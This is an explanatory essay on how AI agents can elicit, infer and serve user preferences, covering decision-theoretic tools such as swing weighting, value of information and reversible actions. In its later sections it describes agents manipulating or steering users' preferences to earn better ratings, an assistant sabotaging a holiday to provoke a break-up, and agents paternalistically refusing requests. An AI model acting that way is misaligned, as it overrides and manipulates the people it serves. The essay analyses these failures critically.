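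- It should leave out considerations that are irrelevant to the decision.
- It should keep facts apart from values.
- It should ask the question that the decision actually depends on.

Most of these carry over to errands. Separating facts from values divides the work between the agent and the user, since the agent can look up journey times but only the user can say how much an hour in the car matters. Refusals are common in surveys. In one that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of people either would not name a sum for cleaner air or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued it highly. A user who replies "whatever you think" may likewise care about the choice. The rule about irrelevant considerations fits less well. The law on pollution damage said that who caused a spill should not affect the value placed on the damage, but nobody has the authority to tell the user that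 a grudge against the restaurant's owner doesn't count.

Gregory and colleagues also recommend many consistency checks. If someone says that one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, the analyst asks whether the first is eight times as good as the third. Such checks catch slips but wouldn't have caught the effect of the arbitrary starting points in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues. A better test for that problem is to change something that shouldn't affect the answers. The agent could start from travel instead of cost, or describe the best possible party and ask what the user would least like to lose. If the weights change a lot, the agent shouldn't rely on them.

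Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, called for a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent common faults in how people construct preferences. One fault they describe is that people try to solve the wrong problem, using objectives they would not consider the most critical on reflection. That suggests the agent should work from objectives and weights the user would still endorse after thinking them over. This standard is hard to apply because the agent may never learn what the user would have thought after another week.

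The code also depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone predicting a decision should include everything that will sway it, good reason or not, while someone helping to make a decision should try to remove accidental influences. An agent trained to guess which venue the user will tap on a phone should predict the restaurant if its photograph is unusually flattering, but an agent helping the user choose should find a fairer photograph.

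There is a little evidence that the code can work in practice. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, trained people on exercises with supplied values, then had them practice on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. They wanted to prevent the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute gets too much weight in some kinds of judgment. The resulting weights seemed free of it, but only two people took part, both managers of oyster habitat.

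### How well people answer the questions

Swing weighting works only if people pay attention to the size of the swing. If the venues differed by £40 instead of £400, and the cost scale shrank to match, the points for cost should fall to about a tenth. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested this in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, the ranges made almost no difference. People adjusted their weights more, though still too little, when they answered swing questions or trade-off questions (how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another). Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off weights between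 0.63 and 0.78.

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 is comparing three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is better than the cheapest on fuel economy, performance and style. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100 and the weight stays at 0.7, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, though it costs only $200 less. If the buyer adjusts the weights only as much as people did in Fischer's swing questions, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. With the right adjustment, the most expensive car wins easily.

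Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the person would consider, rather than the best and worst on offer, and then ask about importance in the usual way. The birthday's cost scale already does part of this, because it ends at the user's budget rather than the highest quote. But the remedy works only if the user knows what a good or bad value is, and someone who has never hired a hall may not. Monat also accepts that adjusting too little often leaves the final choice unchanged.

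The way the agent divides up objectives also affects their weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* that people give an objective more weight when the analyst breaks it into more detailed parts. If the agent replaces "travel" with "driving time", "parking" and "the last train", the user will probably give travel more total weight without caring more about it. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. The effect is less regular for individuals than these accounts imply, since Pöyhönen found that splitting an objective could raise or lower the weight a person gave it.

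Pöyhönen offers a more basic explanation: people use the numbers mainly to show an order. Someone asked to start by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, asked to start by giving 100 to the most important, might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute has half the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second. In the birthday example, if the user gave 100, 60 and 40 only to rank cost first, travel second and talking third, they could as easily have said 100, 90 and 80, and the hall would have won comfortably.

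Pöyhönen recommends that people look at the results and revise them as they go, preferably with an analyst who knows the pitfalls. For Pöyhönen, "the big question" is still whether the methods can give reliable results without an analyst, and that question applies directly to an AI agent. In *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023) had 769 people in Switzerland weight ten objectives for managing wastewater, online and without an analyst. For some of them, the program compared their swing weights with their trade-off weights, pointed out inconsistencies and let them try again. These people did better on a test of facts about wastewater, but they found the extra step demanding and believed they had learned less. Aubert and colleagues say that measuring how people construct preferences remains difficult, so it is unclear whether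 the second attempt gave weights that people would be happier to act on.

The full procedure is also slow. Pöyhönen says that drawing up the objectives takes most of the time in real applications, and Gregory and colleagues imagined three to ten groups of people, each working with an analyst from start to finish. That may be reasonable for a decision about a polluted lake, but a user who wanted to hand off planning a party won't go through it all. An agent can still save them some of the work by collecting the quotes and journey times itself.

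### Rough weights

Exact weights may not be worth much effort. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples used 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated them some time after admission. Dawes took three facts from each student's application (test score, college grades and how selective the college was), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's own judgments had a correlation of only 0.19, though that comparison covered just 23 of the students. Even random weights averaged 0.39, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

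Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. Once they have picked the right attributes and know whether more or less of each is better, many different weights give nearly the same ranking. This can hold even when adding the attributes is the wrong rule. In one experiment, the true value of a shape came from multiplying its features in pairs and summing the results, but an equally weighted sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with that value.

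Equal weights can also settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and their answers reduced to three goals, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted that bullet.

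For the birthday, equal weights give the hall 0.70, the garden 0.60 and the restaurant 0.52. An agent could do a little better by asking the user to rank the three swings and using a formula to turn the ranking into weights. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight such methods with weights that analysts had elicited for real decisions, and the sum reciprocal method comes closest on average. With three attributes it gives weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, almost exactly the same as those from the user's points. The garden's and the hall's scores are also just as close as they were with the user's points, so the agent would still need to ask about travel.

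Rough weights are less safe when options that are good on one attribute are usually bad on another. Suppose one person gives the first of two attributes twice the weight of the second, and another person does the reverse. Dawes points out that if the attributes are unrelated, the two people's totals still have a correlation of 0.80. But if the attributes have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the totals falls to zero. Errands tend to resemble the second case. Once the agent has removed every venue that is worse than another in all respects, the cheaper venues that remain are cheaper because they are farther away, noisier or more work.

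The effect of equal weights also depends heavily on which attributes are listed. If the agent adds parking and train times alongside travel because they are easy to look up, the share of the total weight given to journeys rises from a third to three-fifths, even though the user has said nothing new about journeys.

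## The theory of when to infer, ask or act

Swing weighting, photographs and consistency checks all take the user's time, so the agent has to decide which questions are worth asking. It could instead infer the answer from what it already knows, or act and see whether the user objects. Decision theory gives a way to compare these options.

### Inferring from earlier choices

An agent can use the noisy-choice formula in reverse to infer what a user likes, as with the two earlier restaurant parties. Suppose there are only two types of user. Garden people rate a garden party 2 and a hall party 1, and hall people rate them the other way round. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, one past garden party raises the probability that the user is a garden person to 0.73, a second to 0.88 and a third to 0.95, because each party multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With β = 3, one party is enough to reach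 0.95.

A lot therefore depends on β, which measures how reliably people pick what they like best. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by supposing that people settle for results that are good enough. The formula assumes nothing about how a person chooses beyond how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. But an agent that knows of only two past parties can't measure the shortfall, so its β is mostly a guess.

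The error is worse if the user couldn't afford the hall on either occasion, because both types would then have chosen the garden and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. An agent can guard against this mistake by allowing for the possibility that an option was unavailable. If it thinks there is an even chance that the budget ruled out the hall both times, two garden parties raise the probability of a garden person only to 0.59.

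Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a robot watched a simulated person choose routes around lava. Some mistakes did no harm on average. A garden person would have chosen the garden anyway, so an agent that treats a forced choice as a free one still gets closer to their real preference. The worst results came when the robot imagined better options than the person had and also overlooked some of the bad ones they faced. If a user booked a noisy pub because the only other place with space was a noisier bar, an agent that overlooked the bar and thought quiet restaurants had space would take them for someone who enjoys noise. The average loss from such mistakes was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot imagined better options but overlooked none of the real ones. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming the person had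 many options. For past parties, the agent may be able to do better by looking up what the hall cost.

The formula also counts near-copies of an option as separate options. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. Someone who likes the garden and the hall equally should choose each half the time. If an identical hall opens next door, the formula gives each of the three venues a one-third chance, so the chance of a hall party rises to two-thirds even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

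Random mistakes average out over many choices, but consistent ones don't. If a user always starts booking after the hall is full, their long record of garden parties could look like a preference for gardens, even if they would rather have the hall. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model can't explain people's behavior when their goals are known, it can't infer their goals from their behavior.

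The user may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of movie before settling on thrillers. If the only assumption is that the person's choices improve with experience, so that the average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero, an observer can learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their latest choice. But no method can guarantee to learn how much better that option is than the others, and an agent deciding whether to ask a question needs to know how much the user would lose from a wrong guess. Learning these amounts becomes possible if the person follows the noisy-choice formula and their estimates of their own tastes settle down. Both results concern long series of choices, and few people plan big parties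 often enough to produce one.

### The assistance game

In all these cases the agent only watches. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an example of what researchers now call an assistance game, the user is a player too. The user and the agent share a reward that depends on θ, which only the user sees. Because the reward is the user's, a robot that sees its user reach for coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee instead of getting coffee for itself.

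Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can do as well as possible even if the robot considers only the current situation and its current belief about θ. An agent that is sure the uncle can't eat shellfish doesn't need to remember whether it read this in an old email or asked. But the result assumes that the human and the robot could agree beforehand on how to interpret each other's moves, and a real user who writes "somewhere relaxed" has made no such agreement. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the assumption that the human acts rationally, but its method relies on the human knowing θ.

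*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to conversations. The moves include requests, questions, answers and corrections, and the shared reward goes down when the user has to read a question, write a reply or deal with a wrong action. Asking a question therefore lowers the reward now but may raise it later.

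### What an answer is worth

Say the agent thinks that the hall is the right venue with probability 0.7 and the garden with probability 0.3. The right venue is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 2. Booking the hall now has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

If the agent asks first and the user always answers correctly, it will book the right venue in either case, for a value of 10. The answer is therefore worth 2.4. If the time and annoyance of answering reduce that value of 10 by 0.5, asking leaves 9.5, and the agent should ask.

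The general rule compares the best decision after an answer with the best decision now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

To decide whether to ask a question, the agent works out which action would be best after each possible answer and how good that action would be. It averages these values, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. The difference is the value of information, and the agent should ask if it exceeds the burden of asking. The idea dates from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues are among those who now apply it to agents, and their *Value of Information* (2026) uses a language model to supply the probabilities.

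Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. Suppose the agent is again 70% sure, this time that the user prefers white napkins to blue ones, but the right color is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 9.8. Acting now yields 9.94 on average, so a perfect answer would add only 0.06, and asking isn't worthwhile if it takes away 0.5 points. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80% would ask about the napkins as well as the venue.

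When there are only two options, the value of a perfect answer is the probability of being wrong multiplied by the loss from being wrong. For the venue that is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and for the napkins 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The agent should therefore ask about the venue unless it is at least 94% sure, and shouldn't ask about the napkins even if it has no idea which color the user likes.

A question is useful only if its answer could change the agent's decision, so the best question isn't always the one that removes the most uncertainty. An agent choosing between a restaurant and a hall may have no idea whether the guests would prefer lamb or fish at the restaurant. But if the hall is better either way, the answer can't change the booking.

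If asking takes no time or effort, the answer can't make the expected result worse, because the agent could always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions this claim depends on and some ways it can fail, such as when other people react to the question. An agent that asked the sister which venue she would prefer would get very good information, but the question would spoil the surprise.

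Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge a practical weakness in methods, including theirs, that look only one question ahead. For example, the hall may be the better choice only if the user's grandmother is coming and can't manage the garden steps. Learning either fact alone might not change the booking, so each question seems worthless, even though the two answers together could change it.

### Searching first, and asking early

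Some answers are already in the user's emails or calendar. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search such records, ask the user or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, since the information may not be there at all, so at some point it makes more sense to ask. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a guest's dietary needs are somewhere in the emails, and a single search would find them 60% of the time if they were. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance.

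Wang and colleagues treat the interruption, the work of answering and the delay as separate drawbacks of asking the user a question. In their model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner. The user can answer while the agent collects quotes from caterers, for example, and if the agent finds the information first, it can withdraw the question and spare the user the work of answering. An agent that waits until it is stuck adds the user's response time to the length of the errand. Wang and colleagues assume that searches and answers are never wrong, and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed.

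When several agents work for one person, their questions also compete for that person's attention. Wang and colleagues show that no method of ranking questions that considers each errand separately is always best. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that such theories all predict that a question's value depends on when it is asked, but don't measure the size of this effect.

### When the user can correct a mistake

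The venue calculation assumed that a wrong booking was final. Often the agent can show the user a draft, such as an invitation with the hall's address on it, and change it if the user objects. If fixing a wrong draft costs 1, acting first yields

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7,

which is better than the 9.5 from asking. The user pays for a question every time but pays for a correction only when the agent is wrong. If the agent has already paid a deposit that the hall won't return, so that fixing the mistake costs 5, acting first yields 8.5 and asking is better. With these numbers, acting first is better as long as a correction costs less than about 1.67.

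This calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake. If they notice only half of the wrong drafts and the rest go ahead, acting first yields 8.65, even if each correction subtracts only 1. They would have to catch more than 90% of wrong drafts for acting first to beat asking. That would be hard, given how poorly people judged which plans would help them in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues. Reading the draft also takes time, and if that subtracts 0.3 whether or not the draft is right, acting first loses its advantage.

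How hard a correction is depends on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by whether the agent can undo them. Reading the hall's website leaves nothing to undo. A free hold on a date is reversible, because the agent can release it. Some actions are "compensable", meaning the agent can make up for them with extra money or effort, for example by paying a cancellation fee or sending guests a second email. Others are irreversible, such as letting the sister find out about the party.

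Once the agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planner can avoid the cost of undoing it. If the step was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. Both conclusions follow from the definitions, but they suggest that the agent should do the reversible work first and check with the user just before the first step that would be expensive to undo. A step can also move from one class to another over time. If the hall returns deposits until two weeks before the party, a mistake that costs 1 to fix today may cost 5 next month, so the agent should get the user's approval before that deadline.

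Zhai and colleagues also work out how much to redo when the user changes their mind. The agent should find the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, go back to just before it and keep everything earlier. Suppose the agent has drawn up a guest list, paid the hall and sent invitations when the user switches to the garden. The agent can keep the guest list but will need to send new invitations. This rule minimizes the cost of the change if going back further never reduces it.

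### Waiting before an irreversible step

Sometimes the user can't answer today but will know more next week, after talking to their mother. The agent can then wait before paying the deposit. Economists studied this problem in decisions about developing wild land, which is hard to reverse. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the case for leaving the land alone for now. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of putting off an irreversible step until the decision-maker knows more "quasi-option value", a term the OECD also uses.

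For the birthday, the benefit of waiting has to outweigh the risk that somebody else books the hall. Suppose waiting a week will reveal the right venue for certain, but carries a 10% chance of losing the hall. Waiting is then worth 9.44, compared with 7.6 for a final booking today. It remains the better choice unless the chance of losing the hall is above 43%.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The conversation with the mother fits this assumption because it will happen anyway. But if a user will know what they think of the hall only after visiting it, the agent will learn nothing by waiting a week, so it needs to arrange a visit.

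### Users who don't know the answer yet

So far, the user has always known which venue was right. Suppose instead that they have never thought about it and that, asked in the abstract, they name the venue they would actually enjoy more only 75% of the time. Following their answer yields

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0,

only 0.4 better than the agent's own guess. The question costs 0.5, so it isn't worth asking. If their answers were right only 70% of the time, the question would be worth nothing even if it were free, because the agent's guess is already that good.

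If the agent shows the user mock-ups of both parties and this raises their accuracy to 95%, following the answer yields 9.6, a gain of 2.0. The mock-ups are worth showing even if looking at them takes three times as much effort as answering the abstract question. An agent that finds the abstract question worthless should therefore consider mock-ups before it gives up on asking. A draft that is easy to change can serve the same purpose, because the user sees a concrete party before anything is final.

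London and Mohseni analyze a related way of working out what one wants, which is to divide a vague option into more definite ones. A user who rates "a party in the garden" at 6 may be averaging over layouts they haven't told apart. If they find, on reflection, that one long table would be worth 8 and a buffet 4, they can choose the table instead of accepting the average. London and Mohseni prove that dividing the currently best option has a positive expected gain if the person thinks the versions might differ in value and their current rating equals the rating they expect to give, on average, after thinking. Since thinking takes effort, they should continue only while the expected gain from the next distinction outweighs the effort of making it.

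Dividing an option can also remove the need for a trade-off. The user may be torn between the garden, which is £200 cheaper, and the hall, which is closer for most guests. If the agent finds that the hall costs £200 less on a Sunday afternoon, the hall would then cost the same as the garden and still be closer. If price and distance were the only considerations, the user no longer has to decide how much a shorter journey is worth.

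### What can go wrong with the calculation

All these calculations assume that the agent has a correct model of the user. If the agent takes the three garden parties as free choices, it will be 95% sure that the garden is right. With the venue values above, it will then put the value of asking at about 0.4 and not ask. But if the user could never have afforded the hall, the true probability that the garden is right is 0.5, and asking would have been worth 4.0. The agent skips the question because of the mistake that the question could have corrected. So it would be sensible to ask before a large payment even when the calculated value of asking is slightly too low to justify it, particularly if the agent's confidence is based on a few old choices.

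The agent also has to know how much a question burdens the user and how much the user loses from a wrong choice. A question with a burden of 0.5 on a quiet evening might have a burden of 3 during a meeting, which is more than the venue answer is worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write, which is easier than putting a number on annoyance. The loss from a wrong choice is harder to estimate. Users can say that they are busy, but they may not know how much worse the garden would be than the hall until they have been to the party.

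Finally, the calculation assumes that asking doesn't change what the user wants. The 95% figure for the mock-ups is meaningful only if the user would enjoy one venue more regardless of what the agent showed them. If a flattering picture of the garden makes them want a garden party, the agent has changed the preference it was trying to measure. London and Mohseni's condition about ratings also fails if the user can expect the agent's pictures to make them like the garden more. The value-of-information formula has no term for this influence, so it would count the user's new enthusiasm as something the agent had learned about them.

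## What an agent should serve when wishes change or conflict

A value-of-information calculation needs a number for how good each venue would be for the user. To set that number, the agent must decide which of the user's wishes to count, and those wishes change over time. Suppose the user writes on Monday, "Book the hall, and don't let me go over £800, whatever I say later." The hall with food costs £600. On Thursday the user asks for a £350 band, which would bring the total to £950.

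In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. The assistant can respect Alice's earlier wish or her present one, but not both.

### Instructions, choices and hindsight

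Gabriel separates several goals that people often conflate when they say an AI system should do what its user wants. The simplest, following instructions, doesn't help here because the two instructions conflict. Looking for the intention behind them helps more. The user probably wrote Monday's message with a request like Thursday's in mind, which is a reason to refuse the band. But intentions can rest on a mistake, and the user may have set the limit believing that the hall alone cost £750.

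The agent could look at revealed preferences instead. If the user overspent on the last two parties, their behavior suggests that they will pay for a band. Gabriel objects that people also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. The earlier overspending may be why the user sent Monday's message. People's preferences also adapt to what they are used to. A user who has washed up after every family party may never have thought of hiring help, so an agent that learned from their past choices would leave them to wash up again.

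Informed preferences are what the user would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Serving these preferences works well when the user has made a simple factual mistake. If the hall bans amplified music, the agent should mention it before anyone books a band. It works less well when the agent also corrects the user's reasoning, because the agent must then judge what this person would want if they reasoned well. In the forum post *The self-unalignment problem*, someone asks an assistant to choose a holiday destination for them and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that they want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

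The same post describes the opposite mistake, in which an assistant asked to make someone more productive at work gets them to stop caring about friends, family and art. It fulfills the request at the expense of things the person valued but didn't mention. An agent asked to make a party less stressful could likewise talk the user out of inviting half the family.

An agent can't always choose between an old and a new preference by asking which is better informed, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some preferences simply drift, and then the later one is no better informed than the earlier one. A fully informed user may still want something out of spite, such as seating a former brother-in-law next to the toilets.

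Later satisfaction has the advantage that the user will have been to the party by then, but their answer may depend on when the agent asks. The user may be delighted with the band the morning after, then regret the expense when the credit card bill arrives a month later. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A user with no strong view might therefore end up pleased with whichever party the agent arranged.

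### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties arise from treating preferences as the basic thing to serve. In their account, people build preferences out of values and reasons, so when two preferences conflict, it makes little sense to look for a third preference to settle the matter. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest several:

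- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a wish from one setting carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best.
- It understands the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself.
- It leaves room for those values to change, without manipulating them.
- It respects the preferences and values of other people.

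They still accept numerical scores for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning travel. In these cases, they say, people are usually willing to weigh comfort against price, and a single score can represent the result. So an agent can still compare venues with a weighted table, as long as it doesn't treat the highest total as a definitive measure of what the user values.

On Thursday, an assistant that met these standards might remind the user of Monday's limit, give the new total of £950 and ask whether they want to lift the limit. That seems better than silently obeying either message. But another conscientious assistant might refuse until the user had slept on it, since the user asked for help resisting exactly this. The standards rule out some bad responses but don't determine which of these two is better.

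They also can't replace knowledge of the user. An agent could be honest, careful and respectful, and still book a string quartet for a family that wanted karaoke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and distinguish this from learning how to help. The two are hard to separate in practice, because one user will be grateful for a reminder about the budget and another will find it insulting.

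The more serious objection is that role standards can license paternalism. If a person's values can take priority over their requests, an agent can justify refusing many requests by citing a value. For example, it might refuse to take two quarrelsome cousins off a guest list because the user once said that family comes first. The objection applies more strongly to an agent that aims directly at the user's well-being, another target that Gabriel considers, since it might decide that the user would be better off without a party. A partial answer is that when the consequences fall mainly on the user, the agent can mention the value but should leave the decision to them. It also matters who writes the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to settle them collectively, whereas the documents that now guide the Claude and OpenAI models come from the companies that make those models.

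### When the agent changes the wish

An agent can also change what a user wants, for instance through the first price it mentions or the photographs it chooses. It can therefore get a good rating either by meeting the user's existing wishes or by steering the user toward something easy to provide.

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes how film recommendations could change a viewer's taste. The viewer finds a recommended film only moderately enjoyable but picks another of the same kind because searching takes effort. Repeated exposure tends to make people like things more, so the viewer's taste moves toward the recommendations. The system's predictions then become more accurate even though it has learned nothing about the viewer.

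An agent planning a party may be able to book a restaurant online in one step, while a garden party needs a tent, a caterer and a plan for rain. If the company trains the agent on user ratings, it could learn to suggest restaurants first and describe them warmly, even if nobody intends this.

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of the problem. The usual model of a series of decisions has situations, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for a step is

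R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation before the action, a is the action and s′ is the situation afterwards. Because the reward depends on θ, the same party can be good according to one state of mind and poor according to another. Actions can change θ as well as the situation.

Suppose an agent is planning three family parties. At first the user rates a garden party 8 and a restaurant party 5. After one restaurant party, they would get used to being served, and from then on they would rate restaurants 10 and gardens 4. The agent can book the garden three times or the restaurant three times, and the best plan depends on whether it uses the user's ratings from before or after this change.

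| Ratings the agent adds up | Garden each time | Restaurant each time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the time of each party | 24 | 25 |
| The user's taste at the end | 24 | 30 |
| The user's taste at the start | 24 | 15 |

An agent that adds up satisfaction as it happens will change the user's taste, because the two later parties make up for the disappointing first one. With only two parties, it would have left the user's taste alone, because that would give a total of 16 rather than 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be reversed. If the change raises average satisfaction in the long run, the best plan for a long enough series of decisions always includes making it.

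Judging everything by the user's final tastes gives the agent even more freedom, because their original view no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues think common training methods resemble these two rules. Training recommender systems to maximize clicks rewards satisfaction at the time. People who rate a language model's finished answers judge in retrospect, which may encourage flattery.

Serving a person's initial taste prevents this particular steering, but it can trap people. Someone who loved restaurants at first but later tired of them would keep getting restaurants. This approach can also push people toward a life they would dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An agent that served his initial ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one.

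They compare eight rules and find a weakness in each. An agent that looks only one step ahead can still influence people if the influence works immediately, as clickbait does. An agent that must leave the person's tastes exactly as they would have been without it often can't do anything useful. Picking one taste as the correct one works only if somebody knows which one is correct.

The paper itself proposes that the agent's plan should be at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the user could end up in. If the user would have booked the garden without the agent, three restaurant parties fail this test, because they score 15 by the user's original taste, against 24 for the garden. Finding the same garden tent for £50 less would pass. The drawback is that few plans may pass when those states of mind differ widely, and in some of the paper's examples the only acceptable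 plan is to do nothing.

The numbers in the table would be the same if the user had never been to a decent restaurant and discovered at the first party that they loved it. Most people would call that a good outcome but would object if flattering photographs had produced the same change. Carroll and colleagues accept that a case's mathematical structure may not be enough to show which changes are legitimate. Their examples are also small and assume that the agent knows how its actions will change people. The examples show how a sensible-looking rule can go wrong, but they don't measure how often real agents steer their users.

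### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran object that if an agent can always satisfy a rule by doing nothing, following the rule would often mean doing nothing. They consider influence normal and unavoidable, and would let an agent pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits.

- **Inner coherence.** The agent shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments, for example by pressing the band on someone who is saving for a house.
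- **Reflective endorsement.** When the person looks back at the end, they shouldn't wish the agent had taken some other course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** The agent may change the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The agent shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, as a wide-angle photograph would if it made a small garden look large enough for 40.
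- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence applies to the gap between the user's expected preferences and what they would have been under a baseline, such as having no agent. Suppose the user's liking for restaurants would have stayed at 5 out of 10 without the agent, but with it rises to 6, 7 and then 8 over three parties. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a total limit of 5 would forbid the agent's behavior. But Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. If the baseline for the parties were a human planner who would have raised the user's liking to 6, 7 and 7, the total gap would be only 1, and the limit would allow the same behavior.

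Reflective endorsement wouldn't stop the steering by itself, because the user in the table ends up rating restaurants 10. Preventing it would depend mostly on the limit on influence, but Kanwal and Tran don't say what the baseline should be, how to measure a change in preference or how much change to allow. They call these open research questions, and the paper has no experiments. For now, it is more useful for deciding what to check than for building an agent.

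Kanwal and Tran draw an easily applied distinction between what an agent does, such as holding a date at the hall, and how it presents options, such as the order of venues on the screen. Designers control much of the presentation, so they are responsible for a list that always starts with restaurants, even if the model never learned to favor restaurants. Kanwal and Tran also think the safeguards should grow with the system's influence. An agent that plans one party needs fewer safeguards than one that runs a family's calendar for ten years.

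### When neither option is better

Sometimes the user's wishes conflict even when there is nothing left to find out. Villiger discusses choices between two options that are "on a par", an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good, because they offer different kinds of value. For example, the sister's party could be in the garden, where the family has held every party since she was small, or in the hall, which has room for the old friends she hardly sees.

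A small change to one option can help show whether two options are equal or on a par. If the garden and the hall were exactly equal, taking £10 off the price of the hall should make the user prefer it. If the user still can't decide, the two are probably on a par rather than equal.

Chang says that a person facing such a choice can commit or drift. A person commits by putting themselves behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. For example, the user might decide that this will be the year they bring the old friends back together, which gives them a new reason to prefer the hall. Someone who drifts takes an option without standing behind it.

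Villiger thinks an AI system can help someone commit by discussing the options with them, and that the person can adopt a reason from the system's text if they recognize it as their own. Simply doing what the system recommends doesn't count as commitment. For a user who would rather drift, the agent can pick an option for them, as a coin toss would.

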